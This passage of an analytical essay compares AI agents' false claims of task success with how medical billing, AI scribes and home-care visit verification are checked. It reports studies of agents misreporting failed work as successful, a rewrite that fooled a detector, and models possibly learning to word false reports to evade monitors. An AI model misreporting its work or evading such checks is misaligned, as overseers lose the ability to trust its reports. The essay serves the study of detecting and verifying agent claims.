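Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested how well software can detect agents' false claims of success. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, of which 1,730 had failed.

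Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as claims of success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" counted as admissions of failure. A person who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

| Tasks | Runs | Failures | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
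| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Across all three, 616 runs, about 6% of the total, were false successes. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of the runs it failed, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model often argued that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani suggests that the telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can check the state of the system independently, which may discourage false claims. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants patients to confirm their care, but the result rests on one set of tasks with only 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, any of which might explain the gap.

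The other test was AppWorld, in which coding agents use simulated email, payment and shopping apps. When an agent finishes, it records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani studied 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a result. In 75.8% of them, the agent had recorded "success".

That rate is a poor guide to current agents. The AppWorld models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all old by late 2026. Advani also excluded two agent designs that never recorded a failure, because their records couldn't be used to tell whether the agent could recognise one.

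### Judges and simple classifiers

Advani measured detection using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A detector gives every run a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

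| | Customer service | App tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best model judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Simple classifier, on tasks absent from its training | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| What the detector had to tell apart | False successes and real successes | False successes and admitted failures |

Five models judged the customer service runs under several sets of instructions. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's final message. Even with the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, no judge scored above 0.64.

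The classifiers were much simpler. They counted words and pairs of words in a transcript, gave more weight to the distinctive ones, and learned from labelled examples which of them tended to accompany false success. For the app tasks, they used the list of commands the agent had sent. In a typical false success, the agent sent many commands that read information and then claimed to have finished. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried repeatedly to change something.

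The 0.95 is less useful than it looks because the app-task detector's data contained no real successes. The detector only had to separate agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which anyone could do by reading the result the agent had recorded. A user who receives a report of success wants to know whether it is true, and the 0.95 doesn't measure how well the detector can tell true reports from false ones.

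Advani found that the judges tended to trust confident language. They rated runs with words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted a problem, regardless of what had happened. On the app tasks, they seemed to treat a long series of commands as a sign that the agent had done the job.

These results do not rule out using model judges for this work. None of the five was a leading model by late 2026, and each gave a single verdict on a whole run. FaithDetector, which had a newer model check one claim at a time, did much better in its own test, but the two studies used different tasks and definitions.

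### How many flags would be right

Advani also estimated what would happen if a person reviewed only the most suspicious runs. When the classifier flagged 10% of customer service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. In a batch of 1,000 runs, those rates imply about 69 false successes. A reviewer who checked the 100 flagged runs would find 50 of these false successes and miss the other 19.

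These figures are probably optimistic. They look too good for a classifier with an AUROC of 0.83, so they may come from an easier test, where the training and test runs shared some tasks and the classifier scored 0.94.

The flags would also be less reliable for a more honest agent. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs were false successes and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about seven and raise about 53 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

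Advani reports that the classifier found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of review. This comparison seems unfair to the judge. The published rates imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of all runs could catch only 22% of the false successes, and the real judge caught 13%. The AUROC figures do not have this problem and still clearly favour the classifier.

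The classifier is also fast enough that a company could use it to score every run. It took about a thousandth of a second per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

### When the wording changes

A classifier that learns from words may learn how a particular kind of agent talks about a particular kind of job. Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, and vice versa, and the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Training on runs from 2024 models and testing on newer ones gave at most 0.73. The classifier did better, averaging about 0.91, when the model was absent from its training data but the tasks were familiar.

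With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new type of task, the simplest classifier's score recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. A more complicated classifier got worse, apparently because it overfitted to the small number of examples.

Part of the difficulty is that a run was labelled a false success only if its last message contained a phrase claiming success, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising those phrases. Advani tested for this by removing the last message, and the AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924. This is good evidence that the rest of the transcript also contains useful clues.

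In a more worrying experiment, Advani took 50 runs in which the agent had admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite the last message as a confident claim of success. The classifier flagged ten of them as probable false successes. Each rewritten message claimed a success that had not happened, so a good detector should have flagged nearly all 50. Advani instead treats the ten flagged runs as cases in which the rewriting fooled the classifier.

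The same thing could happen without anyone trying to fool the detector. A developer might release a model that writes "The refund is on its way" where the old one wrote "Your refund has been processed". If developers train a model to avoid the detector's flags, it may learn to word its false reports differently, much as fraudsters learned to put the right doctor's name on a claim.

### Cheap checks for agents

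The 24-hour rule is probably a better model for monitoring agents than a classifier of wording. It compares what a provider claims with what was possible, and a harness's log allows many comparisons of this kind:

| Agent's claim | Quick check of the log | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It read all 40 files | Count the files it opened | A subagent read the rest and has a separate log |
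| All the tests pass | Look for a test run after the last change to the code | The last change affected only a comment |
| It updated the customer's record | Look for a successful command that changed the record | Another program made the update |
| It compared prices from 12 shops | Count the shops whose prices it retrieved | One page listed several shops |

These checks do not depend on how the agent phrases its report, provided that someone can extract the claim. A new model may describe its work differently, but it still has to open a file to read it. Users can make claims easier to extract by asking the agent to list the files it read or the tests it ran.

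The checks also provide stronger evidence than most of Medicare's. A jump in catheter claims is only a reason to call some patients, but a complete log showing that an agent opened 25 files is almost conclusive evidence that it did not read 40. An agent could still pass by reading one line of each file, so the program should also measure how much of each file the agent saw. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the transcript directly against the state of the system.

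A company can run such checks on every job and use the flags to choose which jobs a person examines. It also needs a person to examine a random sample of the jobs that raised no flag. Suppose the checks flag 300 of 10,000 jobs, and a person confirms that 240 of those reports are false. The person then examines a random 200 of the other 9,700 and finds four false reports, which suggests that the checks missed about 194. By that estimate, the checks caught roughly 55% of the false reports. Without the random sample, the company would know only that 80% of its flags were correct.

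CMS records the leads that each of its models produces and what investigators do about them, then updates or retires models on that basis. The same practice would suit a company that monitors agents. If the check for missing test runs produces 50 flags and 48 involve edited comments, the company should make the check ignore comments.

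## Visit notes as proof of work

When an office visit looks wrong, the reviewer usually asks for the doctor's note. The note has to justify the price of the visit, so billing rules strongly influence what doctors write. American payers rewarded longer notes for years, then changed the rules because so much of the extra text was useless. People who ask AI agents for more detailed completion reports could run into the same problem.

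### How a visit gets its level

Doctors bill office visits by level. The codes for patients they already know run from 99211 to 99215, with higher codes for more complex or longer visits. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, by the health data company Trilliant Health, illustrates the stakes with differences of $10 to $40 between codes. These small differences per visit add up to a large sum across a health system.

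Since 2021, doctors have been able to choose a visit's billing level by total time or by the difficulty of the medical decisions. If the doctor uses time, a level 4 visit with an established patient requires at least 30 minutes of the doctor's time that day, including work on the records, and a level 3 visit requires at least 20. The difficulty of the decisions depends on the patient's problems, the information the doctor had to review and the risk of the treatment. The visit must reach the level on two of those three.

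Suppose a doctor spends 15 minutes with a patient who has diabetes and high blood pressure, and adjusts one of their drugs. The visit is too short to bill at level 4 based on time, but it probably qualifies based on decision-making, because two chronic illnesses and a prescription decision both count as moderately complex. The note therefore needs to show which conditions the doctor dealt with and what the doctor decided.

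### Rules that counted entries

Under the earlier guidelines, from 1995 and 1997, the billing level also depended on how much of the patient's history and physical examination the doctor had written down. To bill a new patient's visit at the top levels, a doctor typically had to record at least four details of the complaint (such as its location, severity and duration), answers about ten or more body systems, and an extensive examination.

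A reviewer could check such a note by counting the items in it, which made reviews more consistent. But counting also rewarded doctors for recording information that didn't help the patient. A doctor could ask a patient with a painful knee about vision, digestion and sleep, record the answers and move closer to a higher billing level. Deciding whether to operate might be the difficult part of the visit, but it could take only two lines to record.

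CMS and the American Medical Association, which maintains the codes, changed the rules to reduce paperwork and remove entries that served billing more than care. The new rules base payment on something closer to the real work, but the evidence is no more independent than before, because the doctor still writes the note that records the time and explains the decision.

### Copied notes and templates

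Electronic records had made the old rules very easy to satisfy. A doctor can use a template to fill in a normal examination with one click, or copy yesterday's note into today's.

In 2017 Michael Wang, Raman Khanna and Nader Najafi published a study of 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The hospital's software could distinguish typed text from copied or imported text. In a typical note, clinicians had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36% from other parts of the record. Much of the copied and imported text was probably harmless, since details such as a patient's surgical history stay the same from one day to the next. But a reader who sees that the lungs were clear can't tell whether the doctor listened to them that morning or copied the sentence from the day before.

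The evidence on whether electronic records raised bills is mixed. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha reported in 2014 that Medicare billing had grown at comparable rates in hospitals that adopted electronic records and similar hospitals that did not. A 2022 study by Kartik Ganju, Hilal Atasoy and Paul Pavlou found that hospitals reported more complex patients after adopting software for entering doctors' orders, and that Medicare's recovery audits reduced the effect.

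The audits' effect suggests that some of the increase was upcoding, because an auditor should have less influence on a hospital that is merely recording its patients more accurately. But fear of an audit could also lead an honest hospital to report less than it could justify, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note for the doctor to review. Some scribes also suggest billing codes. According to Bobby DuPre, a medical informatics chief at the health system FMOL Health, scribes affect costs because a tired doctor often writes only enough to justify a level 3 visit, while a scribe's fuller note may show that the visit qualified for level 4 or 5 (Advisory Board, 2026).

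The most careful estimate here is by Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. They studied about 1.2 million visits to 1,565 UCSF doctors, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe, and compared how the two groups' billing changed over time. They measured billing in *relative value units*, Medicare's scale for the work and expense of a service. Doctors who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week than the others, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's prices, and insurers did not refuse their claims more often.

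Part of the gain came from seeing more patients. *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, summarises an editorial that put the increases at about 5.8% in units and 2.8% in visits, which implies that billing per visit rose roughly 3%. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so those who expected to gain most may have signed up first. Holmgren and colleagues also say they could not tell accurate coding from upcoding.

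Other estimates are larger. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a research organisation, described one health system that gained $1,004 per provider per month. This is about four times the UCSF figure, although the two may be based on different prices. Trilliant Health found that high-level visits by established patients rose by seven to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that had adopted scribes. But the analysis had no comparison group, and the 2021 rule change fell in the middle of the period.

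AI scribes do not always add diagnoses. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* found a depression code in 9% of primary care visits with an AI scribe and in 11% to 12% of those without one.

### Missed work or inflated work

Insurers, hospitals and the companies that sell AI coding tools disagree about what the higher levels mean, and all of them have money at stake. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reports that a Blue Cross study attributes $942 million in extra costs through 2025 to AI-assisted coding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such accusations unsubstantiated and points to older and sicker patients. The tool companies blame the billing system, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

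Dai, Kvedar and Polsky's *Policy brief* (2025) makes a good case that some of the increase is legitimate. Busy doctors leave out longstanding conditions and understate how hard a decision was, so a fuller note may correct an old underpayment. But PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of insurers, hospitals and technology companies, warns that even accurate coding can raise spending.

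Some insurers have responded by *downcoding*, or paying for a lower level than the doctor billed. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. PHTI describes some of the new cuts as across-the-board. Such cuts take money from doctors whose notes were accurate and give those without a scribe a reason to buy one.

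Reviewers can compare the note with evidence outside it. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an analysis of maternity patients coded with a serious anaemia that usually requires a blood transfusion. Many of them never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment, and the mismatch contributed to about $22 million in extra spending in 2023 and 2024. A missing transfusion is a much better reason to investigate than a long note, though it doesn't prove that a particular diagnosis was false.

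Dai and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which auditors compare random recordings with the notes that doctors signed. Trilliant Health likewise argues that scribes create the evidence an insurer would need. But GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) warns that some tools may not store recordings and transcripts. If a clinic keeps the note and deletes the recording, a reviewer must again check the claim against a document from the party that billed.

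Even a complete recording leaves out some details. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, researchers tested a scribe on 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines. It recorded 98% of the details correctly with video and 81% with sound alone. The difference arose mostly because people showed a medicine's strength and form without saying them aloud.

The doctor's signature is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In a trial described in *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology*, clinicians kept an average of 78% of the text the AI scribe drafted. The drafts may have been good, or the clinicians may not have read them closely.

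### Fabricated records

A scribe starts from a real visit, but AI can also produce records without one. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in the 2025 federal takedown in which foreign actors used AI to generate fake recordings of Medicare patients giving consent. The researchers also had ChatGPT fill in the standard claim form for doctors with invented data, to show how little effort the paperwork now takes.

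The fake recordings are the more worrying example because a recording seems like independent evidence. It is independent only if someone other than the biller made and kept it. An audio file from the biller gives a payer little more assurance than a note does.

### The cost of asking for paper

Documentation rules also burden honest providers. According to GAO, American clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week and spend seven of them on administration. Amador Medina and colleagues put the average cost of processing one primary care claim at $20.49. PHTI cites an estimate that administrative complexity wastes $266 billion a year across American health care, though only part of that comes from visit notes.

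PHTI describes how some honest requests fail in *prior authorisation*, where an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. A request can meet every medical criterion and still be delayed or refused because the paperwork is incomplete or a name doesn't match. Insurers initially refuse about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, providers and patients appeal 12% of refusals and win 82% of those appeals.

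Appeals reversed about one refusal in ten, and nobody appealed most of the rest. These figures don't show how many refusals are wrong, since people probably appeal the strongest cases, and some refusals concern medical judgement instead of paperwork. The pattern of appeals fits Medicare's random audit, in which missing or insufficient documentation accounts for about two-thirds of improper payments.

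AI may increase paperwork without settling more cases. Participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which a provider's software and an insurer's software send each other automated messages about the same request.

### Who writes an agent's records

Like a doctor with an excellent scribe, an agent can easily produce a long, fluent account of work, whether or not it did the work. So a reviewer first needs to establish who wrote each record of the agent's work.

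| Record | Who produces it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, checklist or progress log | The agent | What the agent reported |
| List of commands and their results | The harness | What the agent ran and what came back |
| Result of a test that the agent wrote | The harness records it, but the agent chose the test | That this particular test passed |
| Order in a shop's database | The shop's software | That the shop received the order |

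A file called "review_log" looks like a harness's log but is really closer to a doctor's note if the agent wrote it.

The test result is a mixed case because a test can really pass without covering what the agent claimed, as happened with the missing indexes.

Smyth and colleagues cite cases in which agents fabricated accomplishments, so a company should keep the harness's log where the agent cannot change it.

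### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

A complete log is hard to use because a long job can produce thousands of entries and the reviewer may care about only one sentence in the report. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a system that lets the reviewer start from that sentence and work backwards.

LEDGER runs alongside the unmodified agent. In the version for OpenAI's Codex, the harness triggers a small program at set moments, such as before and after each tool call. The program copies the session's transcript unchanged and sorts its entries into standard types. It also marks entries it could not interpret, so that gaps stay visible. These steps follow fixed rules, without a model's judgement.

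A second AI model then builds a map on top of the records. It groups each command with its result, groups related commands into phases such as inspection or checking, and treats each file, table or chart as an item that a person can open. It links these items and labels each link to show, for example, that a command produced a table, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim. The reviewer can follow the links from a claim to the work behind it and open the original records.

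Kim and colleagues tried this on two jobs. In the first, an agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. Its first script failed, and the map linked the error to the fix, the successful second run, and the tables and chart in the report. The reviewer could also open a table of missing readings beside the results. This was important because mishandling the missing readings would have changed the hourly averages.

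In the second job, the agent added a route-finding function to a software library, and its tests passed. It then checked how the library handles missing points on a route, added a safeguard and tested that as well. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but the map showed which test checked which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much the evidence covered.

These are demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figures. They acknowledge that the model may group records wrongly or add incorrect links, and that it might produce a different map if run again on the same session. The copied records are much stronger evidence than the links. A link marked "supports" is one model's assessment of another's work, so a reviewer should open the record before relying on the link.

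*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) gives some idea of how often such opinions are wrong. In that study, an AI agent compared 2,335 claims with packets of evidence. The claims came from existing fact-checking collections, not from agents' reports. The agent correctly identified how the evidence related to the claim 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best simpler method. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem, but also 295 of the 900 that the evidence supported.

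At those rates, if only one claim in ten were bad, fewer than one flag in four would be correct. Reviewers would then be like an insurer that refuses valid claims over paperwork.

### The case for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that checking only whether an agent got the right result misleads testers in both directions. An agent can pass a test by finding the answer online, and a capable agent can fail because the test is broken.

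Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. They examined runs by 13 models, looking first at tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where better models did worse. AI judges then read the logs, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found flaws in half of the 50 tasks. In some, the database was wrong, and in others, the official answer broke the airline's policy.

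The researchers measured how often an agent succeeded at a task on all five of its attempts. The average was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% without the flawed tasks. Agents therefore averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed half, which roughly halved the overall score. Such errors also matter for work on false success, because a faulty answer key may mark an agent wrong when it truthfully reports that it followed the policy. Advani's customer-service runs came from a successor to this test, which may have inherited some of the errors.

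A weakness was also visible in the logs but not in the overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though their overall scores were similar. Both models are old now, but an airline choosing between two current ones could face the same problem.

Log analysis may only shift the problem to checking the AI judge that reads the logs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the job, and that people can check a sample of the judge's decisions. Their argument seems right for narrow questions, such as whether an agent issued a refund, but less convincing for broad ones, because confident wording easily misled the judges in Advani's tests.

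Kirgis and colleagues focus mainly on testing agents before release. A user with a finished job has the simpler need of knowing whether the report is true. Checking the outcome can settle that for a flight booking, but not for a review that leaves the files unchanged.

### Longer reports or better pointers

The medical evidence suggests that demanding longer reports does little to make them more reliable. When payers counted the entries in visit notes, doctors and their software supplied more entries. The agents in OverclaimBench also had explicit instructions to explain how they had scoped their reviews, but most of the incomplete reviews still ended in a misleading report.

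Longer reports may even make verification harder, because the agent writes them in seconds and a person has to read them. If an agent claims to have reviewed 40 files but never opened 15 of them, a reader can more easily miss the gap in a ten-page report than in a short one.

It is better to ask the agent to support each factual claim with a record it could not have written. Suppose the agent must list the 40 files and, next to each, the number of the log entry in which the harness showed it the contents. An honest agent that read only 25 files can fill in 25 numbers and leave the other 15 blank. A dishonest or careless agent can invent numbers, but a short program can look them up and find that the entries don't exist or concern another file.

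Nobody seems to have tested this rule directly, so the argument for it rests on how the two kinds of evidence work. A language model can write another convincing paragraph with almost no effort, but the easiest way to get a genuine log entry for opening a file is usually to open the file. An agent could still open a file and ignore it, so the rule makes phantom work harder to claim but does less to prevent exaggerated work.

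Some honest claims will lack a pointer to evidence, because a subagent's log may be missing or the agent may have learned something in an earlier session. Experience with missing records in medical billing is a good reason for the user to mark such claims "unverified" and decide whether they matter enough to check, instead of rejecting the whole job.

### Work that leaves no record

The rule has a limit. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a 60-page contract and say whether anything in it is worrying, and the agent replies that nothing is. The harness can show that all 60 pages reached the model, but not that the model weighed the termination clause carefully. Any explanation the model gives of its reasoning is also a record that the agent wrote.

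Doctors have the same difficulty, since a good doctor may think hard about a patient and decide to do nothing, which leaves less of a record than a needless scan. If users accept only work that leaves a trace, they may get agents that open files, run searches and produce tables just to fill the log, much as the old visit rules led doctors to ask patients with painful knees about their digestion. Checking how long the agent worked has a similar flaw, since an agent can spend an hour on a job without working through the part that matters.

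One partial remedy is to separate what the agent says it did from what it concluded. "I read all 60 pages" needs a pointer to the log. The user should treat "Nothing in it is worrying" as a judgement, perhaps by asking for the clauses that came closest to being a problem and reading those.

Another is to plant known faults, as Smyth and colleagues did when they tested agents. A user could add five bad clauses to a copy of the contract and see whether the agent finds them. If it finds all five, the user can be about 95% confident that it catches more than 55% of such clauses, by the same reasoning as for an audit that finds no false reports. If it finds all of 20 planted clauses, the figure rises to about 86%. Planting faults takes work, and the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. A company that reviews hundreds of similar contracts might find it worthwhile, but someone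 with a single contract would probably do better to have a lawyer read it.

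## Electronic visit verification and confirmation by patients

Much home care leaves no physical evidence that it happened. This includes help with washing, dressing and eating, which Medicaid calls *personal care services*. Auditors have no drug purchase or laboratory sample to check, and the patient, often the only other person present, may be too ill or forgetful to be a good witness.

State Medicaid fraud units obtained 856 fraud convictions in fiscal 2025, and far more of them involved personal care attendants than any other type of provider, according to HHS OIG's *Medicaid Fraud Control Units Annual Report*. *OIG Releases Data Snapshot 2025 Medicaid Fraud Control Units*, from the care providers' association LeadingAge, gives the number for attendants as 326 and for the next largest category as 63. Convictions are a poor guide to how much money Medicaid loses, though, because a case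 against one attendant with a false timesheet is probably easier to win than a case against a hospital.

### How attendants record a visit

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which requires states to use *electronic visit verification* (EVV) for home care under Medicaid. The deadline was January 2020 for personal care and January 2023 for home health services. States without EVV face cuts of up to 1% in federal funding, according to CMS's *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*. The system must verify six things: the type of service, the patient, the attendant, the date, the place, and the start and end times of the visit.

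HHS OIG's *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general, describes how the state verifies visits. On arrival, the attendant opens a phone app or calls an automated number, enters a worker number and confirms the service, and the software records the time. The attendant checks out the same way at the end of the visit. When the provider sends a claim, the state's payment software checks for a visit record with the same provider, patient, service and date, and denies the claim if it finds none.

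| Method | Evidence of place | How a false visit could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Call from a landline | The number belongs to the patient's home | Someone else in the home makes the call |
| Call from a mobile phone | The number is on the patient's approved list | The attendant calls from somewhere else |
| Device kept in the patient's home | The device should never leave | Someone moves it, or uses it for an absent attendant |
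| Phone app with GPS | Coordinates at check-in and check-out | Someone else carries the phone, or the attendant leaves in between |
| Manual entry by the provider | Whatever the provider types | The provider invents the visit |

The app gives the best evidence of where a visit took place, while the landline and the fixed device suit attendants who have no smartphone. CMS does not consider an online timesheet sufficient, even with dual verification, according to slides posted by ADvancing States, an association of state agencies. That seems right, because two people can agree on a time that no device recorded.

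Colorado's app captures the time and place of a visit independently, but the attendant selects the type of service before providing it. That entry therefore records only what the attendant planned to do.

### Manual entries and other gaps

The auditors in Colorado sampled 160 of about 1.3 million claim lines for the year to June 2024. A claim line is one entry on a bill and can cover several visits. The auditors found a problem with the visit records for 91 of the 160 lines, and estimated that 52% of all the lines had such a problem.

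Manual entry was the most common problem, affecting 62 claim lines. Providers may type in a visit afterwards if a phone breaks or an attendant forgets to check in, but those visits are not verified electronically. For one patient, the provider had typed in all 185 visits in a year. Another claim line covered 58 visits, all entered by hand with the explanation that staff forgot to clock in or out.

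Colorado replied that the law permits manual entries, that only 19% to 25% of visits had them, and that the auditors' 38% suggested an unusual sample. The figures may not conflict, because the state's is a share of visits and the auditors' is the share of lines with at least one manual visit. If 20% of visits were manual and each line covered two visits, about 36% of lines would include a manual one. The state also argued that a rigid cap could disrupt patients' access to care, which is a fair objection to a cap but not to asking a provider why its staff forgot 58 times.

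Some of the other gaps came from how the state used the records:

- One claim line covered 29 dates, but the system held visits for only six of them. The payment software did not match every date before paying.
- For 55 lines, the state's database showed the patient's address although the visit record contained no location. The software had filled it in.
- For 16 lines, nobody had followed up a warning that the attendant's phone was away from the patient's home.

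In one case, GPS records showed an attendant at a patient's home on five consecutive days, but a different attendant signed the timesheets. The provider said that the first attendant had car trouble and the second had filled in. If so, the patient may have received the care, but somebody checked in under the name of an attendant who wasn't there.

Another provider billed for an average of 121 hours of care a day over eight days, but its timesheets supported only about five hours a day. The provider said it had put March dates on months of earlier care after delays in renewing patients' eligibility. Again, the impossible total proved that the claim was wrong, but not that the care was never given.

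New York's state comptroller found similar weaknesses. Newsday's *DiNapoli's audit questions billions of dollars in NY's home health care program* reports that 44% of the services had no verification and that one provider billed $207 for a single second of care. The law firm Rivkin Radler's page *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)* says the audit also warned that providers could alter visit records before submitting them, without giving a reason or telling the state. Medicaid had paid $9.7 million for home services billed for periods when the patients were in hospital. New York State (2026) told CMS in April that it now requires verification for all services with in-home visits and that its investigators use the data.

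States can close some of these gaps. HHS OIG's *Kansas’s Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved* found that Kansas providers could claim for visits outside the system. Kansas agreed to change this, and the inspector general marked its recommendation as implemented in March 2026.

Nobody seems to have measured how much fraud the systems prevent. Congress's budget office forecast in 2016 that they would save $290 million over ten years, according to the disability advocate Carr's *The Real Story Behind Electronic Visit Verification*. Medicaid spent about $13.3 billion on personal care in fiscal 2015, according to MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019), so the forecast savings are roughly 0.2% of spending a year. HHS OIG's *Use of Electronic Visit Verification Data for Medicaid Personal Care Services* (2024) announced a national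 evaluation, but it will examine how complete the data are and how states use them, not how much fraud the systems stop. Prosecutions of home care businesses have continued, and HomeCare (2026) reported new charges against two people in Minnesota in December, over $2.7 million.

### Objections from workers and patients

Many attendants and patients dislike the systems. Shestack, in *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients*, calls the tracking rigid and invasive, and argues that the government subjects low-paid workers and the people they care for to constant scrutiny to hold down costs. Carr calls widespread fraud in personal care a myth and suggests that software companies promoted it because they stood to gain. Providers complain about the administrative work, and the National Alliance for Care at Home, a trade group, wants Congress or CMS to reduce it (*Medicaid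 and Electronic Visit Verification*, 2026).

In response to privacy concerns, CMS says the software needs to record a location only at check-in and check-out, not throughout the visit. Colorado also lets attendants provide care at places such as a church or a park. This addresses the fear of continuous tracking, but a patient who likes to go out will still generate more warnings and paperwork than one who stays at home.

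Carr's claim that the fraud is a myth is hard to reconcile with the convictions. But a few hundred convictions a year in a very large workforce don't show that fraud is common, and most honest attendants are burdened by a system whose benefit nobody has measured.

### Presence without care

Perfect GPS records would show that a phone was at the patient's home at 9:00 and again at 11:00. They would not show that the attendant did any work, such as helping the patient wash, or even stayed for the two hours, since CMS does not require tracking between the start and end of a visit.

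In the part of Colorado's programme where patients hire and manage their own attendants, all 50 of the sampled lines had timesheets with dates and times but no tasks. HHS OIG asked CMS to decide whether about $45.7 million of federal money was allowable. Colorado replied that CMS had approved its approach and that no federal rule required a list of tasks. A list would let an auditor compare the tasks with the patient's care plan, but the attendant would still write it, so it would have the same weakness as a doctor's note. To learn much more about what the attendant did, an auditor would have to ask the patient.

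### The patient as witness

In traditional Medicare, every patient can check what providers bill in their name. The *Medicare Summary Notice* lists the billed services, and a patient who finds a catheter on it that she never received can report the supplier.

The government also pays for *Senior Medicare Patrol* projects, which train older volunteers to teach others how to spot and report fraud. The inspector general publishes their results, most recently in HHS OIG's *2024 Performance Data for the Senior Medicare Patrol Projects*:

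| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Active team members | 5,532 | 5,643 |
| Individual interactions with or for patients | 270,348 | 283,724 |
| Expected Medicare recoveries | $111.3 million | $35.1 million |

The number of conversations barely changed, but expected recoveries fell by two-thirds. According to HHS OIG's *2023 Performance Data for the Senior Medicare Patrol Projects*, most of the 2023 money came from one case, in which a nurse practitioner had billed for genetic tests and medical equipment. A few patients' reports seem to lead to recoveries large enough to make up for all the rest.

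Even the larger figure is tiny beside traditional Medicare's improper payments, which run to tens of billions of dollars a year. The inspector general thinks the projects may deserve more credit, because nobody can track every report from the patients they taught or count the false claims that providers never sent for fear that a patient would notice. National Law Review reports that the inspector general's hotline handled almost 31,000 tips in one reporting period, with $121 million in expected recoveries from complaints. Those tips can come from anyone, including employees, so they don't measure what patients notice.

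Asking patients to confirm their care can fail for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Many patients never read the notice, or assume that an unfamiliar company is the laboratory their doctor uses. A patient with dementia may not remember whether the attendant came on Tuesday, so a relative or neighbour may be a better person to ask. When thieves bill under a stolen identity, the patient can truthfully deny receiving anything, but the notice may arrive after the thieves have been paid, and nobody will read it if the patient has died. An investigator who calls a phone number supplied by the thief may reach an accomplice.

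Collusion between patients and attendants is the hardest problem. Patients who choose their own attendants also have to review the timesheets. A patient who approves 30 hours for a friend who worked 15, and takes a share of the pay, will also confirm the 30 hours if asked.

An interview can overcome some of this because an investigator can ask what happened instead of asking for a yes or no. The number of interviews needed depends on how much of the billing is false. If half of a provider's visits never took place, asking five randomly chosen patients about one visit each gives a 97% chance of finding at least one false visit, if the patients remember and answer truthfully. If only 10% are false, five interviews give a 41% chance, and the investigator needs 29 for a 95% chance. Interviews therefore work well against a provider that invents most of its visits, but are expensive to use against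 one that bills for only a few false ones.

### Five ways to check the 40 files

People who use AI agents can copy most of these controls. The methods below are inferred from how the evidence works, because nobody seems to have tested them as a set. The example is the agent that reported checking 40 files for errors but read only 25.

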